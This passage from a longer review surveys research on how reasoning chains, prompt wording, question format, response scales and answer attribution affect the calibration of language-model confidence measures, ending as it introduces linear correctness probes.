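The left side is the marginal confidence in $a$. A token score read after one chain gives only the last factor, the conditional confidence $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the chain the model happened to write.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. Sixty chains end at A and 40 at B, and each time the model gives 0.99 to the letter it writes and 0.01 to the other. Token confidence is 0.99 on every run, yet the marginal confidence in A is

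$$0.60 \times 0.99 + 0.40 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

If A is correct, the runs have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 60%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.39. All 100 scores are equal, so they cannot separate the right runs from the wrong ones.

The entropy of the final letter is 0.08 bits after any one chain and 0.97 bits over all chains. The difference, 0.89 bits, is the information that the chain carries about the answer. The model's uncertainty remains, but it is now about which chain the model will write.

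Higher confidence after reasoning is justified if accuracy rises with it. This can happen, for example, when the chain of reasoning contains a finished calculation that makes the answer much more likely to be right.

### Higher confidence in wrong letters

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer the MMLU exam questions twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy. It also raised the average probability each model gave its chosen letter, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

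Part of that difference could come from the scale. Scores for right answers start closer to 1, so they have less room to rise. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds four percentage points and going from 0.75 to 0.94 adds 19, but both multiply the odds by about five. Multiplying every answer's odds by the same factor would keep the answers in the same order while making the scores too high.

The table shows each model's ECE without and then with reasoning. The last column covers only questions where the model chose the same letter both times.

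| Model | All questions | Same letter both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Accuracy can't change in the last column, so the entire increase there comes from the confidence scores. Across all questions, the two GPT-4o models became better calibrated, presumably because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. On subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely helped accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

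Fu and colleagues also describe a question about which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model reasoned that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, but then correctly chose it as the exception. Its confidence was about ten points higher than without reasoning, even though its answer contradicted that reasoning. In another example, the model reasoned coherently but mistakenly and gave the wrong answer letter a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. Conditional confidence can therefore still carry some information about errors, though these are two hand-picked cases.

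### Confidence in a conclusion already drawn

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a similar rise in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, and Qwen3-VL at 8B and 32B with and without a request to reason, plus a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to reason. In one example, the right answer is 2 inches but the model answers 3. The probability it assigns to "3 inches" rises as the chain converges on that answer, and ends higher than it was without reasoning. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning, meaning that the final tokens mostly repeat a conclusion already in the chain.

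The researchers judged each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how quickly errors disappear as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without reasoning and then with it. To get the "yes" probability, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was confident.

| Test | Accuracy | Answer probability | "Yes" probability | Sampling agreement |
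|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert exams) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Ranking answers by their probability worked less well after reasoning in all 16 combinations of prompted model and test. Ranking them by sampling agreement worked better in all 12 combinations outside pet breeds, but worse for all four models on pet breeds. Welch and colleagues call agreement robust under reasoning, which slightly overstates the results given the decline on pet breeds.

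To test their explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA chains that named the model's final answer, replaced each mention with a mask, and recomputed the answer's probability. The prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so changes in accuracy could not affect the comparison. On MathVista, random masking did considerable damage, perhaps because a mathematical argument no longer holds without some of its steps.

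Welch and colleagues report that confidence rises by about the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. The ranking gets worse because the rise varies between chains for reasons unrelated to correctness. If the rise were equal in every chain, the ranking would not change. For example, chains that name the answer more times end in higher confidence, even among wrong answers. Chain length can't explain the rise, since longer chains tend to end in lower confidence.

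### Better stated confidence in reasoning models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same 32-billion-parameter base models:

- R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview with Qwen2.5-Instruct
- GLM-Z1 with GLM-4
- EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct
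- Qwen3 in thinking mode with Qwen3 in non-thinking mode.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and, for each answer, chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

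The published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The count is still 27 of 30 if either model is left out.

The ordinary models in this study also reasoned step by step, so Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning, whereas Fu and colleagues compared reasoning with none. To see when the difference appeared, Yoon and colleagues stopped the chains of reasoning at various points and asked the models for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the chain. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before any reasoning and worse at the end. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding, although the two studies used different measures.

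The researchers then edited the reasoning chains of R1-Distill-Qwen. With the full chains, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042. When GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives and changes of mind and kept only the steps that supported the answer, the ECE rose to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.109 but also raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. After this second edit, almost all of the model's stated confidences were 95% or 65%, and most of the answers at 95% were right.

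When a model works through several answers in its chain of thought, it may get some of the information that a researcher gets from repeated sampling. If it reaches A, then B, then A again, it can take that disagreement into account when it states its confidence. If the chain of thought supports only A, it contains no sign that another attempt might have ended at B.

Ordinary models can learn this style from a few examples. Giving GLM-4 three of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains as examples lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

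### Measure, models or format

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Welch and colleagues kept the models and questions the same, and reasoning still made one measure worse and another mostly better. Token probability and stated confidence also differ without long reasoning. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and state their confidence, and later to choose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The models without reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with thinking off.

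On multiple-choice questions, the token probability of the answer letter separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a labelled scale. Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision to answer or withhold better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The median difference for token probability was 0.02. When Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with token probability, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. This counts against the explanation that the model simply withheld answers below some level of stated confidence. The gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with thinking on).

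Token probability is often the better guide to whether an answer is right when the model hasn't reasoned, but it can lose that advantage after reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer's probability ranked answers at least as well as the "yes" probability on three of the four tests before reasoning, but worse on all four afterwards. A probe can be less sensitive to whether the model reasons. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the probe's AUROC differed by at most 0.004 between the instruct and thinking modes of Qwen3-4B.

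Calibration also depends on the kind of model, even when the measure is always stated confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compares ordinary models with reasoning models trained either on other models' long chains of reasoning or by reinforcement learning. Both kinds of reasoning model were better calibrated than ordinary models on tests that demand reasoning. On factual tests, small models trained on other models' chains were often worse calibrated than ordinary ones.

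Calibration doesn't keep improving as models reason for longer. Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, and calibration did not reliably improve. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when they judged how sure experts were of statements about climate and health. Models that could search for evidence reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone.

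*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Going from low to high reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. The same rise on questions the models got right could have improved calibration.

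Question format explains less of the disagreement. Reasoning worsened the ranking by token probability on both OK-VQA, which is open-ended, and MMMU-Pro-Vision, which is multiple choice. Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence improved on both open-ended trivia and multiple-choice exams.

Format did matter in Yoon and colleagues' three exceptions, which all concerned AUROC on multiple-choice questions. In these cases, the ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they chose the nearest option. Yoon and colleagues call the resulting advantage unearned. The missing option is real evidence of a mistake, but that evidence comes from the list of options, so a model answering an open question would not have it.

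In Welch and colleagues' study, reasoning raised the ECE of the "yes" probability for all four prompted models on OK-VQA and lowered it for all four on MMMU-Pro-Vision. This could be another format effect, or the subject matter may be responsible, since reasoning also lowered all four models' accuracy on OK-VQA. None of these studies asked the same questions in both formats, so the effect of format can't be separated from that of the questions.

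### When wrong answers coincide

Sampling agreement averages over chains, so in the worked example it gives 0.6 instead of 0.99. But it can reveal errors only if wrong chains reach different answers. Suppose three of eight answers are right. The right answer is the most common if the other five all differ, but if those five are the same, the wrong answer is the most common, with an agreement of 0.625.

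Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects this by switching the thinking mode of Qwen3 8B and 32B on and off, with the weights unchanged. Olmo-3-Think 7B and 32B and Gemma 3 12B and 27B served as comparisons. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. For a problem with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ are the particular answer $a$, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same is

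$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The table shows the average of $C$ with thinking off and then on.

| Test | Format | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open-ended | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | open-ended | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | open-ended | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 options | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

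In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when thinking was on. The formats have different baselines, because in multiple choice, random picks among three wrong options match a third of the time. On open-ended problems, thinking also reduced the number of different answers, for example from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500.

A model gets fewer problems wrong when it thinks, and the ones it still gets wrong may be harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. Thinking still raised $C$ in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine 95% intervals excluded zero, all on multiple-choice tests, so the main evidence is that all nine differences were in the same direction.

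Agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with thinking on. For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four tests combined. Welch and colleagues mostly found the opposite, but their models gave only an answer when they did not reason. Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per problem even with thinking off, so it was presumably still writing out its working. With thinking on, it averaged 7,066. The two results are consistent if some reasoning makes agreement more informative and much longer reasoning makes it slightly less so.

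Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A user who relies on agreement will therefore get fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are harder to detect.

Lucky guesses put a further limit on any confidence score in multiple choice. If a model with accuracy $a$ either knows the answer or guesses, and a guess succeeds with probability $c$, it knows a fraction $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. No score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

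$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of its valid answers to GPQA-Diamond, which limits its agreement AUROC to a maximum of 0.735. Its observed AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor when compared with that maximum than with 1. For Qwen3 8B on the same test, thinking raised the maximum from 0.838 to 0.902, but the observed AUROC rose only from 0.735 to 0.742.

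Althoubi also fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For Qwen3 8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was positive with thinking off and negative with it on. For Qwen3 32B, it was negative in both modes. Each weight measures what a signal adds to the other five, so a negative weight does not prove that a high log-probability predicts errors when used alone.

### Confidence over the whole chain

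Researchers can also average token confidence over the reasoning, not just the answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages the negative log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for the others. The average over a chain of reasoning tends to be higher when the chain ends in a correct answer, although a few tokens with very high confidence can hide a long stretch of low confidence.

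*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that much of what such scores detect is the length of the chain. Althoubi found that output length alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice tests, probably because the length of a written solution varies more with difficulty in competition mathematics. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, a count of words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a correction for length.

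### Token, stated and sampled measures on science questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, compared these kinds of measure on science and mathematics questions. Their 20 models came from these families:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss
- Mistral, including the reasoning model Magistral
- Llama 3 and 4
- Qwen3
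- DeepSeek-R1 versions of Llama and Qwen
- Gemma 3.

In a multiple-choice experiment, Müller and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to each of the four answer letters. Reasoning models produced a chain of reasoning first. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, and so did the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread it more and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this. The comparison is less fair to Magistral, which rarely finished its reasoning, so they cut off its chains and added a sentence that made it answer.

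In another experiment, 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote 685,000 long answers, ten for each prompt. The best-calibrated measure was the share of the ten answers that agreed. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and had no meaningful relationship with correctness in the instruction-tuned models. It tracked correctness somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hard GPQA and SciBench questions. The probability a model assigned to "true" when asked to check its answer was also a poor guide to correctness. A measure that multiplied token scores over the whole response fell towards zero as responses grew longer.

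Agreement may not work as well for ordinary multiple choice as it did in this experiment. For questions with options, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and agreement was the share of samples that gave the same verdict. If one option in four is right, a model that rejected every option would have perfect agreement and 75% of its verdicts would be correct, even though it never selected an answer.

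## How the wording of the request changes the confidence score

Instructions come before the answer, as a chain of reasoning does, so they can also change the answer's token probabilities. The same model can assign very different probabilities to the same answer when one prompt contains only the question and "Answer:" and another asks for a short guess and the probability that it is right. A multiple-choice prompt usually differs from an open-ended one in its instructions as well as its list of options, so the instructions may account for some of the difference in confidence between the two formats.

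### One answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated the effect of the wording by keeping the answer fixed. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, all without options, which gives 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers kept each guess, its stated probability and its grade, and recomputed the token confidence of that same guess after different texts. They call the text before the answer the scoring context, and they compared three:

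- **Bare context:** the user's message contains the question and "Answer:", and the guess opens the model's reply.
- **"Answer:" slot:** the message contains only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:" and the guess.
- **"Guess:" slot:** the message contains the full request for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:" and the guess. This is where the model originally wrote it.

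| Score | Mean | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence, "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token confidence, "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. A change of scale could explain the rise in the mean but not the rise in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, which an increasing change of scale preserves. Some right answers must have moved ahead of wrong ones. Random variation between readings can't explain this either, because repeating the calculation of token confidence in a fixed answer gives the same result. The scores in the two contexts must therefore depend on partly different things.

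Average ECE is nearly the same in the two contexts, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel. Mean token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The context that looks better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are. If a model is right 60% of the time, the "Guess:" slot's mean confidence of 0.732 is much closer to its accuracy than the bare context's 0.149, but if it is right 40% of the time, the bare context's mean is closer.

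The AUROC of stated confidence falls between those of the two token readings, so the context can determine which measure performs better. Counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts, the better measure changed with the context in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC and in 8 under ECE. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, many base models did not follow the requested layout, so Kim and Kang had to drop a large share of the base models' answers.

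### Which words make the difference

Kim and Kang built up the request in steps and rescored the same answers after each step to find out which part affected the confidence score. Every reply in the table begins with "Guess:".

| User's message | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Full request without the probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
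| Full request | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to be brief made the largest difference. Models were told not to write a complete sentence, which probably made token confidence depend less on phrasing and more on the choice of answer. Asking for a probability raised the scores but barely changed their order.

Token confidence in a given context is also higher for answers the model wrote in that context. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers to the same questions, using only the instruction to give a short guess. The two sets had almost the same average score in the bare context, but in the "Guess:" slot, the answers written there scored 0.187 higher than the second set, as expected when a model always writes the most likely next token.

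Smaller changes in wording may have little effect on the confidence score. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence measures on 11 models, using open-ended questions and several equivalent prompts. Most measures gave similar scores across the prompts. These prompts differed in formatting, whereas the largest jump in the table above comes from asking for a different kind of reply.

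A confidence score that stays steady when a request is reworded can still be a poor measure. Most of the measures that Xia and colleagues tested also changed too little when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. Their simulation shows how standard evaluation can miss this. A hypothetical measure based only on how hard each question is, regardless of the answer, has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would be perfectly robust to rewording, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question because it would give both the same score.

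### What a list of options stabilises

Kim and Kang repeated the test on SciQ and MMLU in multiple-choice form, where the model replied with a letter. Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed the AUROC of token confidence by only 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for open-ended questions, and it never changed which measure had the higher AUROC. Most of the change came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the average for the other four was 0.016.

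The multiple-choice prompt in the bare context already told the model to reply with one letter and nothing else, so the fair comparison is with open-ended questions that already include the instruction to give a short guess. For those questions, AUROC changed by 0.050, almost as little as with options, and again no flip was distinguishable from noise. The ranking may therefore be steadier because the form of the answer is fixed, rather than because the set of answers is closed. Showing the options without any instruction about the reply would separate the two explanations, but this experiment did not include that condition.

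Even when questions included answer options, rewording the request changed Qwen3.5-9B's level of confidence. The ECE of its token confidence changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, while no other model's changed by more than 0.057.

### Grading and spelling

Stricter grading can favour one confidence measure over another even though the confidence scores stay the same. When Kim and Kang switched to exact matching, accuracy fell. In the bare context, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the fall brought accuracy closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. The difference in ECE between the two measures shifted by 0.181 in favour of token confidence. In the "Guess:" slot, both measures were above accuracy and their ECE rose by about the same amount, so the difference shifted by only 0.005.

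Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. For each TriviaQA question, the researchers gave the model a correct answer that it had not written and asked how likely that answer was to be right. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form of the answer than for the first alternative spelling listed, and 0.152 higher on questions where the two differed. The models also tend to use the main form themselves.

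Across all four datasets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. The spelling of a correct answer could therefore affect its confidence more than its correctness did. On TriviaQA, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the correct answer in its alternative spelling.

### Asking about the question or about the answer

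Zong and colleagues found that stated uncertainty did better on open-ended questions and stated confidence did better on multiple choice, but they worded the two requests differently. For uncertainty, they asked the model "how uncertain you are about the question", and for confidence, they asked how sure it was about its answer. The first request is itself unclear, because a model that can name several headache drugs might reasonably rate the question as easy or report uncertainty about which drug to name.

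The reversal is in the averages, and individual results vary a good deal. The table shows the ECE for three models on three of the tests, first with the prompt about the question and then with the prompt about the answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComparisonQA (multiple choice) | 0.089, 0.036 | 0.224, 0.195 | 0.331, 0.326 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 0.079, 0.103 | 0.283, 0.226 | 0.247, 0.261 |
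| MATH-Perturb (open-ended) | 0.521, 0.526 | 0.587, 0.609 | 0.473, 0.480 |

Asking about the question lowered the error for all three models on the open-ended test, but by no more than 0.022. On the yes/no questions, two of the three models did better when asked about the question.

Each prompt also produced a new set of answers. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-Perturb was 1.7 percentage points higher with the prompt that asked about the question, and for a heavily overconfident model, that alone could explain most of the prompt's 0.022 advantage. The scales also run in opposite directions, with a high number meaning doubt in one prompt and certainty in the other. Scoring the same answers under both requests, as Kim and Kang did with their contexts, would remove the difference in accuracy. Until then, the reversal between formats is a good reason to use the same request in both, but weak evidence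 about which request suits which format.

### Whose answer the model is judging

Models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", by the percentage the model gave, and by its rating on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer was presented as the model's own. The figures are averages over six open models, except in the last row.

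| Questions | "True" probability | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU without options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

On MMLU, the bias was larger with options than without them for every way of asking, so researchers who compare formats using only the model's own replies could mistake part of this bias for an effect of the options. The averages also combine models with very different biases. When the request was for a percentage on MMLU, the bias was 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 in Qwen3 30B.

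Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this improved calibration. But they had each model judge all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the judged answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would lower the ECE. Before relying on the method, one would want evidence that, among answers the model chose itself, it makes confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

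The wording changed along with the source of the answer. In the percentage version, the prompt asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) changed only a line that named the author of the text. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the line named the model itself rather than another model, a difference of less than 2% of the scale's range. The label did not affect whether models corrected wrong answers, since all 34 versions in that test corrected every one.

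The larger effect could come from the answer's position in the conversation, or from comparing the model with a user rather than with another model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a related effect on decisions. Models tended to stick with a visible earlier answer when it was their own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model.

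A model can appear biased towards its own answers simply because it agrees with them. Kim and Kang did not tell the models who had written the answers they were shown. On questions the models had got wrong, they still gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, perhaps only because they agreed with their own.

### One number or one for every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models judge the four options one at a time. The confidences should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to between 198% and 315% when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when it appeared as the user's. The totals within each range varied with how the researchers asked.

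Asking for the probability of every option at once avoids the contradiction. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of 11 models, with the analysis plan published beforehand. Their multiple-choice prompts told the model to make the probabilities sum to 1. True/false questions asked for a single number. In another test, the prompt supplied an answer and said that the model had written that answer itself. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

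| Test | Request | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true/false) | one number | 82% | 92% |
| SciQ (4 options) | one number per option | 96% | 91% |
| SAT reading (4 options) | one number per option | 94% | 82% |
| LSAT logic (5 options) | one number per option | 59% | 84% |
| HaluEval (supplied answer) | one number | 52% | 69% |

Models were underconfident on two of the three tests that asked for a confidence score for every option. The request itself may contribute, because a model that gives 4% to each of three wrong options can't give the right one more than 88%, however obvious it is. But models were strongly overconfident on the third, the logic test, so difficulty matters too.

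Michael and colleagues varied difficulty separately by asking models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the prediction was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, called the hard–easy effect, and in both cases noise in the reported confidence could produce much of it. Two formats that differ in difficulty can therefore differ in overconfidence even when the request for confidence is worded identically.

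### The response scale

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very little of the range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Token probabilities do not cluster in this way. In the study by Michael and colleagues, fewer than 1% fell on multiples of five percentage points.

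Dai and Wang then changed the scale. To judge each one, they rescaled the replies to run from 0 to 1, chose a cut-off, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. If $H$ is the share of right answers above the cut-off, $F$ the share of wrong answers above it, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, their measure is

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

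The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is meant to compare how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well the model does the task itself. Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 gave a higher ratio than a scale from 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-$d'$ for every model.

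The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale may depend on the analysis. The paper defines both parts of the ratio using the same confidence scores with different cut-offs, whereas $d'$ normally comes from performance on the task. The cut-offs for meta-$d'$ were 0.90 and 0.95. Only one possible reply is above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with two on a scale from 0 to 20 and ten on a scale from 0 to 100. AUROC needs no cut-off, so it would be a fairer way to compare the scales.

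The same caution applies to results from a scale of 60 to 100. The ratio fell for every model, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2, and replies stayed bunched near the top. If a model still writes "95" to mean 95%, rescaling turns its answer into 0.875, which is below both cut-offs. Some of the apparent loss could therefore come from rescaling answers that were not given on the new scale.

Tests with unusual ranges show more directly that models don't fully adapt to the scale they are given. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of replies, although they are only one in five of the available numbers. Up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the range. The same model can therefore seem better or worse at judging its own answers depending on the scale, much as people's overconfidence depends on whether they choose between two answers or produce a range.

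### What to report about a confidence score

Kim and Kang also examined 12 published studies that compared stated confidence with a measure based on probabilities or sampling. The studies used 15 such measures, nine obtained under prompts that did not ask for confidence and six under prompts that did. For four of the 15, the study did not fully specify the context. The counts show that published comparisons use the same name for measures of different things, but not how common this problem is, because Kim and Kang chose the studies for this purpose.

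For others to interpret a confidence score, a report on it should give:

- **The full prompts**, both the one that produced the answer and the one used to score it, including the chat format and the point where the answer begins. "We did not ask for confidence" is not enough, because two such prompts can favour different measures.
- **The exact answer scored**, who wrote it, and whether the prompt presented it as the model's own. Scoring the reference answer in place of the model's answer lowered mean token confidence in the "Guess:" slot from 0.732 to 0.273. It also raised AUROC slightly, because the score then drew on the answer key.
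- **What the request was about**: the question, one answer, or every option, and whether the numbers had to sum to 1.
- **The response scale**, with the meaning of its end points, the conversion to a probability, and how often each value occurred.
- **The calculation for answers of several tokens.** Using only the first token instead of the whole answer changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.05 to 0.06 on average.
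- **The grading rule**, and a measure of discrimination such as AUROC alongside the ECE.
- **The method and bins behind the ECE.** In these experiments they mattered least, with an average effect of 0.027 or less.

Every scoring context affects the confidence score, so the right one depends on the use. If an application uses token confidence to decide whether to show the model's answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring it in the prompt that produced the answer. If the application checks answers from elsewhere, it needs a threshold set on answers from the same source. The threshold should also be set in the context where the application will use it, because in all 20 combinations, a calibration curve fitted in one context increased errors in the other.

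## What probes of internal states read in each format

Question format can affect a probe even though the probe does not need the model to state its confidence and can read activations from before the answer begins. The activations come from processing a particular prompt, and the probe learns from graded answers in a particular format. It can therefore pick up signals other than confidence that correlate with correct answers in that format.

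### Building a correctness probe

At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector of numbers, often a few thousand of them, called a hidden state. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat{p}(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to answers labelled right or wrong. The score depends only on how far $h$ lies along the direction defined by $w$.

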